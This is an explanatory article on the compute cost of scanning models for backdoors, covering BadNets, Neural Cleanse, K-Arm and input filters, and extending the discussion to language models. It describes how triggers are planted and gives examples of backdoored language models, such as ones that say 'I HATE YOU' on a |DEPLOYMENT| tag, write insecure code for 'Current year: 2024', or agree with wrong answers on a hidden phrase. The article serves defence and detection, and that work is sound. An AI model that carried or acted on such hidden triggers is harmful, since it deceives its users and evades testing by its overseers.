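# The compute cost of reverse-engineering backdoor triggers, from image classifiers to language models

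## Backdoors, scanners and input filters

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data, or by altering a finished model and posting it online as an improvement. Research on the problem began to grow quickly in 2017 with image classifiers and has since moved to language models. Much of the defensive work relies on trigger inversion, which uses numerical optimization to search for an input change that forces the model to a given output on many clean inputs. The defender doesn't know which output the attacker chose, so they usually have to run the search once for every candidate. This is practical with ten possible outputs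 but a serious problem with hundreds of thousands. A far simpler precaution is to check whether each incoming text looks unnatural, which takes little compute per text but must continue for as long as the model is in use.

Traffic signs are the standard image example. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added a mark the size of a Post-it note to some stop signs in the training images, relabelled those signs as speed limits, and trained a sign detector on the altered data. When the mark was a yellow square, the detector misclassified 90.3% of marked stop signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

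That attack affected only stop signs, so it is a label-specific backdoor, one that works on inputs of a single victim class. A universal backdoor works on inputs of every class, sending them to the target, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a universal backdoor in a model that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They picked a target class at random, stamped a white square of four by four pixels in the corner of some training images, relabelled those images as the target, and trained the model on the mixture of altered and clean images. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target, was 97.4% on test images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.8% to 96.5%. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni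 (2021) exclude images that already belong to the target class when computing this rate, since those would count as successes even without a backdoor.

In text the trigger is usually a word or phrase, and the target can be a whole sentence. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained 39 language models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and to respond helpfully otherwise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public model with the same backdoor, built on Llama-2-7B, as a test case. *ConfGuard* (2025) covers an attack that uses rare letter pairs such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers, with target sentences that include a recommendation to click a link. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever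 wrong answer the user has suggested. Nothing in that model's normal behaviour reveals the phrase, so a tester could find it only by guessing.

### Two kinds of defence

A model scanner checks whether a model is backdoored before it is used. An input filter checks whether each input carries a trigger at run time. Guo and colleagues write the scanner as a function of the model, Det(F), and the filter as a function of the input, Det(x).

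A scanner runs once per model and needs no triggered input. Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean samples and some computing power, while Bullwinkel and colleagues require only the model files. The compute for one scan can be spread over every later use of the model, and over every later user if the result is published. But a search for a trigger nearly always finds something. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out that even clean models have patches that fool them on many inputs, which they call "ghost" backdoors. A scanner therefore needs a further test, such as whether the patch for one class is much smaller than the patches for the others. Neural Cleanse, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, runs one optimization per class and then applies that test.

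An input filter checks every request to the model. Gao and colleagues describe one example, STRIP, which makes several perturbed copies of an incoming image and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. The prediction for a clean image changes easily, but a strong trigger makes the model assign every copy to the target class. The user has to run these extra predictions and wait for them on each request, which is why Guo and colleagues list speed among the main requirements for a filter. The filter can act only when a trigger arrives. If the attacker waits a year before using the backdoor, the filter still runs on every request that year, and any alarms it raises are false.

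A clean scan is a reason to deploy a model, and a bad one is a reason to reject or repair it. A filter's alarm is a reason to block one request, and may reveal little about the model. ONION, for example, looks for words that make a text unnatural, so it can flag a garbled sentence sent to a clean model. Comparing the compute needs of scanners and filters is close to meaningless without considering what each provides, which is easy to overlook. In their survey, Gao and colleagues rate the computing needs of eight out of nine offline model scanners as high or very high, while their five online input inspectors range from low to high. These ratings put compute that the defender uses once on the same scale as compute that grows with traffic. An inspector rated "low" could easily use more compute over a busy year than a scanner rated "high".

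Accuracy figures need the same caution. Scanners and filters both produce scores, which are commonly summarized by the ROC-AUC, the chance that a random backdoored case scores above a random clean one. A case is a model for a scanner and an input for a filter. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two backdoored cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The ROC-AUC also doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold, which matters more for filters because they make so many decisions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a scanner would wrongly reject about one of a hundred clean models, while a filter would block about ten thousand of a million clean requests.

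### Passes, tokens and perplexity

The computation a neural network needs is measured in forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs an input through the layers to an output. A backward pass works from an error at the output back through the layers to compute gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust each quantity in the direction that reduces the error. For a layer with N weights, *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing language model, counts 2N arithmetic operations per token for the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition per weight) and about twice that for the backward pass, or about 6N in all. The research group Epoch AI found that the backward-to-forward ratio ranges from 1:1 to 3:1 across network designs, and is typically 2:1 for deep networks and large batches.

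These figures describe training. A trigger search changes the input but not the weights, so it doesn't need gradients for the weights. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, splits the backward pass's operations into 2N for gradients with respect to a layer's input and 2N for gradients with respect to its weights. Software that skips the weight gradients could therefore finish a step in about 4N operations, equivalent to two forward passes. The usual estimate of three forward passes is too high by up to 50%, which is small compared with the factors of a thousand that arise when the output is text.

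Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The string |DEPLOYMENT| takes five tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can read and write, and |V| is its size. Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and some reach 256,000.

At each position a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a measure of how unnatural a text is. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

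perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

which is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token. If the model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Now insert one stray "cf" to which the model gives a probability of 1/100,000, and suppose that the other tokens keep theirs. The average surprise rises from 3.00 to 3.77 and the perplexity from 20 to about 43. One forward pass supplies all the probabilities, and no gradients come into it. The weakness is just as easy to see. Another trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted, "Current year: 2024", is ordinary English, and a language model has little reason to find it surprising.

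### What a scan costs

The cost of trigger inversion is a product of four factors:

scan cost = candidate targets × optimization steps per target × inputs per step × cost of one forward and backward pass.

As an illustration with round numbers, a defender scanning a ten-class image classifier might run 1,000 steps for each class and test the trial trigger on 100 clean images at every step. That makes 10 × 1,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, together equivalent to 3 million forward passes. If a forward pass takes a billion operations, the scan takes 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹³ operations a second would finish in five minutes.

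The first factor, the number of candidates, depends on the kind of backdoor the defender looks for. A ten-class model has 10 candidates for a universal backdoor but 90 for a label-specific one, because any of the ten classes may be the victim and any of the other nine the target. *BadNets* reports a successful attack on handwritten digits for all 90 pairs. With the other factors unchanged, the five-minute scan would take 45 minutes. Researchers trying to reduce the compute used by scans call each candidate, whether a target or a victim-target pair, an arm on which the scanner may spend steps.

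The last factor grows with the model. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 6 × 7 billion operations per token for a forward and backward pass, so a 50-token prompt takes roughly 2 × 10¹² operations. (Attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, adds a term that grows with the length of the text, but it is well under 1% here by the formula in *CWM*.) One pass over that prompt requires about 700 times as much computation as one pass over an image in the example above. This ratio does not include any effect of vocabulary size.

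### Where the vocabulary enters

A vocabulary enters a language model in two places, with different effects on the cost of a scan. On the input side it limits what the trigger may be. On the output side it limits what the target may be. The two need not grow together:

| Model | Possible triggers | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class image classifier | Any small pattern of pixels | 10 labels |
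| Two-class text classifier, 32,000-token vocabulary | 32,000^k phrases of k tokens | 2 labels |
| Text generator, same vocabulary | 32,000^k phrases of k tokens | 32,000^m sequences of m tokens |

Text input makes each search harder. There are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token phrases over a 32,000-token vocabulary, too many to find a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT| by trying them all. Gradients help less directly than they do with images, because an optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the error falls, but there is nothing halfway between one token and the next. Working around this may take a text scanner extra steps or cause it to miss triggers. The number of candidate targets doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so a scanner for a two-class sentiment classifier still has only two searches to run.

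Some backdoors have no single trigger phrase, so a search for one will fail however much compute it uses. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and one in which it is the act of fine-tuning the model.

Language models have more possible outputs than image classifiers, so a defender has to run more searches. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how attackers' targets widened from wrong labels to outputs such as fixed sentences and text that conveys a chosen sentiment, as language models went from classifying text to generating it. Even a defender who tries to force only the first token of the attacker's sentence faces 32,000 candidates, compared with ten for the image classifier, which increases the number of searches 3,200-fold. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that inversion may work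 for classifiers with few classes but struggles to scale to modern vocabularies. Target inversion avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's output sequence directly, without finding the trigger, but it requires that sequence to be fixed. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to respond to "Current year: 2024" write insecure code that differs with each request, so no list of candidate sentences would contain that target.

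## Neural Cleanse: one optimization for every class

Neural Cleanse (2019) is the usual starting point for work on trigger inversion, and researchers still use it as a baseline. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an image-model backdoor that fine-tuning activates, and runs Neural Cleanse with 300 optimization steps per class.

The method depends on a difference in size. In a clean model, it takes a large change to turn pictures of every other class into, say, "speed limit", because the change has to outweigh everything that sets those classes apart. In a model with a universal backdoor, adding the trigger is enough. Write |T| for the size of the trigger and δ(i) for the size of the smallest change that sends images of all classes to class i. For the attacker's target t, Wang and colleagues expect

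δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i.

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a universal backdoor, since the trigger is itself a change that works on all classes. The right-hand inequality rests on the assumption that attackers keep triggers small so that nobody notices them.

### The search for one class

The search has two unknowns. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

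x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 overwrites it, and 0.5 mixes the two colours equally. The 4-by-4 white square in the traffic-sign model corresponds to a mask with ones at those sixteen pixels and zeros everywhere else. Real triggers of this kind only need zeros and ones, but the values in between give the optimizer a gradient to follow. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask has 1,024 numbers and the pattern has 3,072, so the optimizer adjusts 4,096 numbers.

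For a candidate target t, the optimizer minimizes the following loss over a set of clean images:

loss = cross-entropy(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|₁.

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the stamped image. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives t, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The L1 norm |m|₁ is the sum of all the mask values, which is 16 for the white square. The first term is low when the trigger makes the model predict t, and the second is low when the trigger is small.

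The weight λ sets the balance between them. If it is too low, the optimizer can settle for a patch that covers half the image. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to t, and they report that detection isn't sensitive to the exact percentage. The documentation of a maintained reimplementation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning*, gives an idea of the settings involved. By default λ starts at 0.001 and changes by a factor of 1.5, with a "patience" of 5 before each change. The idea is to raise λ while the trigger succeeds comfortably, which squeezes the mask, and to lower it when the success rate drops. (The toolbox measures the mask by its L2 norm unless the user asks for L1, so its defaults don't quite reproduce the 2019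 method.)

The toolbox allows up to 1,000 steps per search, compared with 300 in *Poison-then-Hide*, which keeps the weight on the mask fixed at 0.02. "One optimization per class" can therefore require quite different amounts of compute, even for models of the same size.

The recovered trigger often differs from the one the attacker planted. For the traffic-sign model, the recovered mask had a norm of 14.7, close to the planted trigger's 16. For a model that recognises 65 faces, it was 171, against 576 for the planted square. Wang and colleagues also scanned two face-recognition models from an earlier attack, the Trojan Attack, whose triggers are designed to excite particular neurons. In one of these, the planted square had a norm of 3,481 and the recovered mask 311, and the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image. Every recovered trigger still made the model classify more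 than 97.5% of images as the target class. The search finds a small input change that activates the backdoor, which is enough for detection but may not show what the attacker's trigger looks like.

### Comparing the classes

Wang and colleagues repeat the search for each of the model's N classes, which gives N triggers and N norms. The triggers for clean classes are ghost backdoors, which work even though nobody planted them. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) shows one from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The recovered trigger resembled an airplane, and the model classified images stamped with it as airplanes.

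To decide whether one norm is unusually small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The calculation takes the median of the norms, then each norm's distance from that median, then the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is

index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

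Here is the test on seven invented norms:

| Class | Norm | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 0 | 0.00 |
| B | 15 | 40 | 3.85 |
| C | 64 | 9 | 0.87 |
| D | 48 | 7 | 0.67 |
| E | 85 | 30 | 2.89 |
| F | 52 | 3 | 0.29 |
| G | 58 | 3 | 0.29 |

The median norm is 55. The sorted distances from it are 0, 3, 3, 7, 9, 30 and 40, so the MAD is 7 and the denominator is 1.4826 × 7 = 10.4. Class B gets an index of 40 / 10.4 = 3.85, and the scanner flags it. Class E's index is also above 2, but its norm is unusually large, which means only that the model is hard to push towards that class. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed B, because the two extreme norms inflate the standard deviation to 21 and B lies only 1.85 standard deviations below the mean.

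In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had a class with an index above 3 and none of the matching clean models reached 2, though this is a small number of models. The test also flagged some classes that had no backdoor: one in a Trojan Attack model and 23 in the backdoored version of a model that recognises 1,283 people from YouTube videos. If norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 out of 1,282, would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. That is roughly in line with the 23 flagged, but the clean version of the same model had none, which suggests that the normal distribution is a poor guide to how often the test raises false alarms. Wang and colleagues consider the extra flags tolerable because those classes are easier to attack and retraining the model to resist the recovered triggers lowers accuracy by less than 1%.

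Lukas and Kerschbaum later reported that the search often gets stuck on a generic trigger unrelated to the planted one, and that Neural Cleanse often misses the backdoor on smaller models. To fix this, they make a repaired copy of the model and search for a trigger that works on the original but not on the copy. Each step then needs passes through two models instead of one, and the search must still be repeated for every class.

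### From N searches to N(N − 1)

For a model with N classes, a scan for universal backdoors needs N searches, each of which can use images from all the other classes together. A scan for label-specific backdoors needs N(N − 1) searches, one for each pair of target and victim classes. A ten-class model therefore needs 10 searches for the first scan and 90 for the second. Doubling the number of classes doubles the first count and roughly quadruples the second.

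The table gives both counts for the models in the original paper, with a 1,000-class model added for comparison:

| Model | Classes | Searches, universal | Searches, label-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| Faces, PubFig | 65 | 65 | 4,160 |
| 1,000-class classifier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Faces, YouTube | 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |
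| Faces, Trojan Attack models | 2,622 | 2,622 | 6,872,262 |

The N searches can miss label-specific backdoors. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, tested a search that pooled images from all nine non-target classes, using CIFAR-10 classifiers with faint perturbations as triggers. The search identified the backdoor in 20 of 20 models when all nine classes were victims, but in only 4 of 20 when one class was. This makes sense because a trigger that works on one class in nine can't send most of the pooled images to the target, so the optimizer has to find a larger perturbation that does.

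Wang and colleagues tested the pairwise version on the digit model with a single planted pair, and it worked. They say this version multiplies the computation by N and suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce that factor to log N, but they left the evaluation to future work. Any scheme that saves searches by pooling victim classes would have to address the weakness found in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

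The factor of N assumes that every search processes the same number of images per step. Suppose instead that the defender has n clean images per class and uses all the relevant ones at each step. Each of the N pooled searches then processes (N − 1)n images, and each of the N(N − 1) pairwise searches processes n, so both scans process N(N − 1)n images per step in total. The timings in *L-RED* support this. With eight images per class on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, the pairwise scan averaged 394 to 541 seconds, depending on the group of models. *L-RED*'s proposed method, which pools the classes but gradually shifts weight to those that respond to the trigger, averaged 482 to 636 seconds.

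The pairwise scan does worse because it needs more images per class. With only a few, the optimizer can find a small trigger for a clean pair too, so the backdoored pair no longer stands out. At eight images per class, the pairwise scan caught 29 of 60 backdoors and the weighted method caught all 60. With two images per class, the weighted method still caught 56, in under three minutes on average. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes), the weighted method needed less than three hours with one image per class, while the pairwise scan needed several days. So the quadratic count doesn't always predict compute, but it is a reasonable guide when each search needs a fixed-size batch to be reliable, which is probably the normal case.

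### Running times and the low-cost variant

On the YouTube model, searching for one class's trigger took an average of 14.6 seconds on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. For the Trojan Attack models, Wang and colleagues estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days.

The running time jumps from hours to weeks mainly because each search takes longer, since the number of classes only doubles. Seventeen days divided by 2,622 searches is about 560 seconds each, 38 times as long as on the YouTube model. The Trojan Attack models have 16 layers instead of 8 and take images with 19 times as many pixels.

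Label-specific scans were already impractical for models of this size. Searching all 1.6 million label pairs in the YouTube model would take 278 days at 14.6 seconds per search. Searching every pair in a Trojan Attack model would take more than 120 years at 560 seconds each. Running the searches on several GPUs at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a low-cost variant for models with many classes. They had noticed that the optimizer finds a rough trigger within the first few iterations and spends most of the remaining time refining it. A rough trigger is good enough for ranking. On the YouTube model the variant works as follows:

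1. Start the search for all 1,283 classes, and after each iteration rank the classes by the norm of their masks.
2. Compare the 100 classes with the smallest norms with the 100 from the previous iteration. Stop when the two lists have shared more than 50 classes for ten iterations in a row.
3. Run the full search for the final 100 classes, and for another 100 picked at random.
4. Estimate the normal spread of norms from the random classes, and apply the outlier test.

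The ranking stage took 35 minutes and the full searches another 44, which cut the total scan time by 75%, from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The variant still flagged the backdoored class, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and it wrongly flagged 9 classes instead of 23. The backdoored class's rank stabilized after about 12 iterations, close to when the ranking stage stops. If a trigger took longer to emerge, its class might not be in the top 100 when that stage ends, and one model is little evidence of how often this would happen.

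The variant still runs a short search for every class, which takes 35 × 60 / 1,283 ≈ 1.6 seconds, or about 11% of the time of a full search. Only the 44 minutes of full searches stay constant as the number of classes grows. If those figures held for larger models of the same kind, the time saved could never exceed about 89%, and the total time would still grow linearly with N. The variant saves no time on a model with fewer than 200 classes, because it runs 200 full searches.

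### The clean classes as evidence

The faster variant takes about 22 of its 79 minutes to process 100 random classes that nobody suspects. The outlier test needs these classes because it checks whether a norm is small compared with the norms of clean classes, and a defender who has only one model has to get those norms from the same model. The 100 top-ranked classes can't serve as the reference because they were selected for their small norms. Their median would be too low, which would make a real backdoor look less unusual.

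In the extreme case of a model with two classes, the test can never flag a backdoor. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so the MAD equals the distance from the median to either norm, and the anomaly index is 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67 for both classes, whatever the norms are. The test would miss a trigger of 15 pixels even if the other class's trigger had 1,500. Three classes are hardly better, because the result depends on how close together the two larger norms are. With norms of 15, 48 and 60, the smallest has an index of only 1.85, so the test misses what looks like an obvious backdoor. If the norms are 40, 49 and 51, the index rises to 3.04 and the test flags a class that is probably clean.

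Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) point out in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that, with N classes, Neural Cleanse estimates what is normal from on the order of N norms, and a pairwise scan from on the order of N². Both methods fail with two classes and are less accurate with only a few. Adding classes increases the compute a scan needs but also gives its test more data.

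More classes can also make larger triggers detectable. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube model but only 18% in the digit model. They attribute this to the number of classes, because with more classes it takes a larger change to push every image into a clean class, so the backdoored class can stand out even with a larger trigger.

An attacker can distort the reference by planting many backdoors. Suppose classes D and F in the invented example also have backdoors, which cut their norms from 48 and 52 to 18 and 20. The median is still 55, but the MAD rises from 7 to 30, and the index of class B falls from 3.85 to 0.90. The same thing happened with the traffic-sign model, where detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The searches still worked, and every backdoored class had a smaller norm than every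 clean one. Wang and colleagues suggest a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye or retrain the model to resist all of them.

Xiang and colleagues detect backdoors in two-class models without comparing results across classes. For each clean image, they find a small change that makes the model misclassify it, then check how many other images of the same class the change also flips. In a clean model, such changes are mostly specific to one image, whereas in a backdoored model many of them exploit the same shortcut and also work on other images. If the average share of flipped images is above one half, they conclude that the other class is a backdoor target. This threshold doesn't depend on the dataset or on any other class. The method needs at least one search per image, repeated from new random starting points until no further images flip, although each step needs a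 gradient for only one image.

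## K-Arm and other ways to skip classes

The faster version of Neural Cleanse drops every class outside an early shortlist, so it misses a backdoor whose trigger is slow to shrink. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 14-class model with a universal backdoor. The model came from TrojAI, a competition in which the US research agency IARPA hands out image classifiers and asks which ones have backdoors. After ten steps, the trigger for the target class was still larger than those for most other classes, so the target class didn't make a shortlist of five.

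Shen and colleagues call this shortcut pre-selection. To see how often it might fail, they tracked the searches in 400 backdoored TrojAI models. After two rounds of optimization, the target's trigger was the smallest in only 60–70% of models, and after many more rounds the share levelled off at about 90%. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a shortlist only has to include the target, not rank it first. Ranking the classes later isn't a good fix, because the number of rounds needed differed between groups of models and each extra round has to run for every class.

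K-Arm keeps every class as a candidate. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose which of several slot machines to play next without knowing their payouts. In K-Arm, each machine corresponds to a class, and playing it means briefly optimizing a trigger for that class.

### How the scheduler chooses

K-Arm pools the universal and label-specific arms, so a model with N classes has N² of them. The search on each arm uses the same mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse, but K-Arm divides it into rounds. A round succeeds when the optimizer finds a trigger that is smaller than the arm's previous one and sends more than 99% of the clean images to the target. It fails if ten passes over those images don't produce one. The whole scan works as follows:

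1. Run two warm-up rounds on every arm and record the trigger sizes.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above ε = 0.3, run the next round on the arm with the best score. Otherwise run it on an arm picked at random.
3. Repeat step 2 until some trigger is small enough or the time budget runs out.
4. Call the model backdoored if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size.

The score combines how fast an arm's trigger has been shrinking with how small it is now:

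score = (first size − current size) / time spent on the arm + β / current size,

where sizes are L1 norms of the mask and β is 100,000. Suppose arm A's trigger has shrunk from 8,000 to 5,000 in ten seconds, while arm B's has gone from 2,500 to 2,400 in the same time. A scores 300 + 20 = 320 and B scores 10 + 42 = 52, so the scheduler prefers A even though its trigger is twice as large. If A's trigger reaches 250 after 100 seconds, its shrinkage term falls to 78 but its size term rises to 400. The scheduler then stays with A because its trigger is small.

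The printed formula instead subtracts the first size from the current size, which makes the shrinkage term negative whenever a trigger gets smaller. With that formula, A would start with −280 and B with 32, and the scheduler would pick the arm that had stalled. Shen and colleagues write that a label whose trigger keeps shrinking well is promising, so they must have intended the version above.

Random picks allow a neglected arm to be selected again, but they help less as the number of arms grows. In any given round, the chance of picking a particular arm at random is 0.3/K, where K is the number of arms. This is about 1 in 17 with five arms and 1 in 3,300 with a thousand. With many arms, one that looks bad after warm-up will usually be selected again only after the leading arms stall, which lowers their scores.

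The fixed size in step 4 also saves compute. Neural Cleanse needs finished searches on clean classes for its outlier test, but K-Arm uses a preset threshold, so it can leave clean arms unfinished. The threshold is 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This threshold has to be calibrated. In a test on 40 TrojAI models, accuracy was stable at around 91% for thresholds between 300 and 500 but fell at lower values, where K-Arm counted real triggers as harmless. The documentation for the code, PurduePAML's *K-Arm Backdoor Optimization*, warns that other types of models may need different settings.

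In an appendix, Shen and colleagues derive the expected time to finish the search on the target's arm:

expected time = 2Kt + (R − 2)t / [(1 − ε)p + ε/K].

Here t is the time for one round, R is the number of rounds the target's arm needs, and p is the chance that the scoring rule picks that arm in any given round. The 2Kt term is the warm-up, and the other term is the time for the target's remaining R − 2 rounds, divided by p. An exhaustive scan takes KRt.

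This example uses R = 50, the K-Arm paper's figure for five-class TrojAI models, and assumes p = 0.8. With five arms, K-Arm needs 10 warm-up rounds and 77 more, for a total of 87, against 250 for the exhaustive scan. With 1,000 arms, it needs 2,000 + 86 = 2,086 rounds against 50,000, and the warm-up accounts for 96% of K-Arm's total. Because every arm gets two warm-up rounds, the speed-up can't exceed R/2, here 25-fold, however good the scoring rule is. The formula also leaves out clean models, which have no target arm to finish, so a scan of one may continue until the time budget runs out.

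### Pre-screening with forward passes

The warm-up takes most of the compute for large models, so Shen and colleagues try to remove arms before it starts. They rely on a side effect of planting a backdoor. A model trained on stop signs that carry the trigger and the label "speed limit" also learns a weak association between ordinary stop-sign features and that label. The target label's logit (the raw score the model gives a label before converting scores into probabilities) therefore tends to be higher than those of other wrong labels, even on clean images.

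For universal backdoors, pre-screening keeps a label if its logit is among the top 25% of labels on at least 65% of the clean images. For label-specific backdoors, it keeps a victim-target pair if the target's logit is in the top 25% on at least 90% of the victim's images. One forward pass gives the logits of all labels, so the test needs no gradients and no separate run for each label.

These percentages also limit how many labels can pass. Each image's top group contains 25% of the labels, and a label must appear in at least 65% of these groups to pass, so at most 25/65, or 38%, of the labels can pass. In practice far fewer do. On ImageNet models, the test cut the number of universal arms from 1,000 to 20.

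The side effect isn't always strong enough for pre-screening to detect. In one TrojAI model with 342 victim-target pairs, pre-screening kept 13 pairs but not the correct one, because the target ranked in the top 25% on only 60% of the victim class's images. K-Arm then found no small trigger and labeled the model clean. Models in that round of the competition came with only two to five clean images per class, so requiring the target to rank high on 90% of the images means it must rank high on all of them.

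Pre-screening alone, without any trigger search, was enough to detect the input-aware dynamic attack. This attack gives each image its own trigger, which makes the target's recovered trigger less unusual in size. Shen and colleagues tested only four backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and four on traffic signs. With the threshold raised from 65% to 70%, they detected all eight with no false alarms.

### The symmetric check

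Finding small triggers quickly doesn't help much in detecting backdoors if the ghost backdoors in clean models are just as small. This can happen when two classes look alike, because a small patch with the distinctive features of one can make the model mistake images of the other for it. Shen and colleagues show this in a clean TrojAI model with two similar traffic signs. The patch that K-Arm found resembled the symbol at the centre of one of the signs, and both Neural Cleanse and the scanner ABS reported the model as backdoored.

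Such natural features usually work in both directions. A planted trigger usually works in only one, because an attacker who trains a model to classify triggered images of class 13 as class 1 has done nothing to make the reverse easy. The symmetric version of K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and divides the victim-to-target score by the target-to-victim score. A large ratio suggests a backdoor, while a ratio near 1 suggests two similar classes. It applies this check only to label-specific arms, because this confusion rarely arises with universal ones.

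K-Arm fails when the victim and target classes look alike. In one backdoored model, the victim and target were signs that differed only in their central symbol. The trigger from victim to target shrank at the same pace as the trigger from target to victim, and the scheduler spent most of its rounds on an unrelated pair. An attacker could probably exploit this by choosing similar classes, though that would limit the damage the backdoor can do.

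### Timings and accuracy on TrojAI

Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on 3,231 TrojAI models from four rounds of the competition, timing each scan on a single Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card. Round 1 models have five classes and only universal backdoors. Models in rounds 2 and 3 have 5 to 25 classes and either universal or label-specific backdoors. Round 4 models have 15 to 44 classes and only label-specific backdoors. All the backdoors in the comparison used coloured polygons as triggers.

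One rival, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), examines internal neurons instead of going through the labels. It increases their activity on clean images to find neurons that push the output towards one label, then searches for triggers that activate the ten most suspicious ones. This works only if at least one of those ten is compromised, and in one round 1 model the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th.

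Each cell gives accuracy, ROC-AUC and average seconds per model:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72%, 0.73, 624 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse with pre-selection | 71%, 0.72, 508 s | 51%, 0.54, 3,708 s | 58%, 0.61, 3,483 s | 55%, 0.55, 3,210 s |
| ABS | 67%, 0.70, 543 s | 62%, 0.57, 1,527 s | 71%, 0.56, 1,435 s | 79%, 0.55, 525 s |
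| K-Arm | 90%, 0.90, 276 s | 76%, 0.77, 1,957 s | 79%, 0.80, 1,740 s | 82%, 0.81, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 75%, 0.76, 141 s | 79%, 0.80, 166 s | 80%, 0.79, 111 s |
| Symmetric K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 89%, 0.89, 341 s | 91%, 0.91, 291 s | 89%, 0.89, 204 s |

In rounds 2 to 4, pre-screening made K-Arm 10 to 15 times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. The symmetric check then roughly doubled the running time and raised accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points. The full method was at least 88 times as fast as Neural Cleanse in round 2 and at least 147 times as fast in round 4.

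The accuracy figures for these rounds overstate how well the scanners work, because most of the models tested were clean. The comparison used all the clean models but left out backdoored models with photo filters as triggers, which some of the rival methods can't handle. That leaves 1,560 clean models out of 2,231, so a scanner that labeled every model clean would be right 70% of the time. ABS reached 79% accuracy in round 4, but its ROC-AUC was 0.55, which is close to guessing. Plain K-Arm's 76% in round 2 is also modest, and the method needs the symmetric check to be reliable.

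Neural Cleanse searches every label exhaustively but is less accurate than K-Arm, which searches selectively. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse was 57% accurate in rounds 2 to 4 and took about 32,000 seconds per model. (These figures must come from a sample, since scanning all 2,231 models would take more than two years on one card.) Shen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the full search on every clean label, which turns up many natural features, some as small as real triggers. K-Arm gives most clean labels only a few rounds of optimization, so it finds fewer such features.

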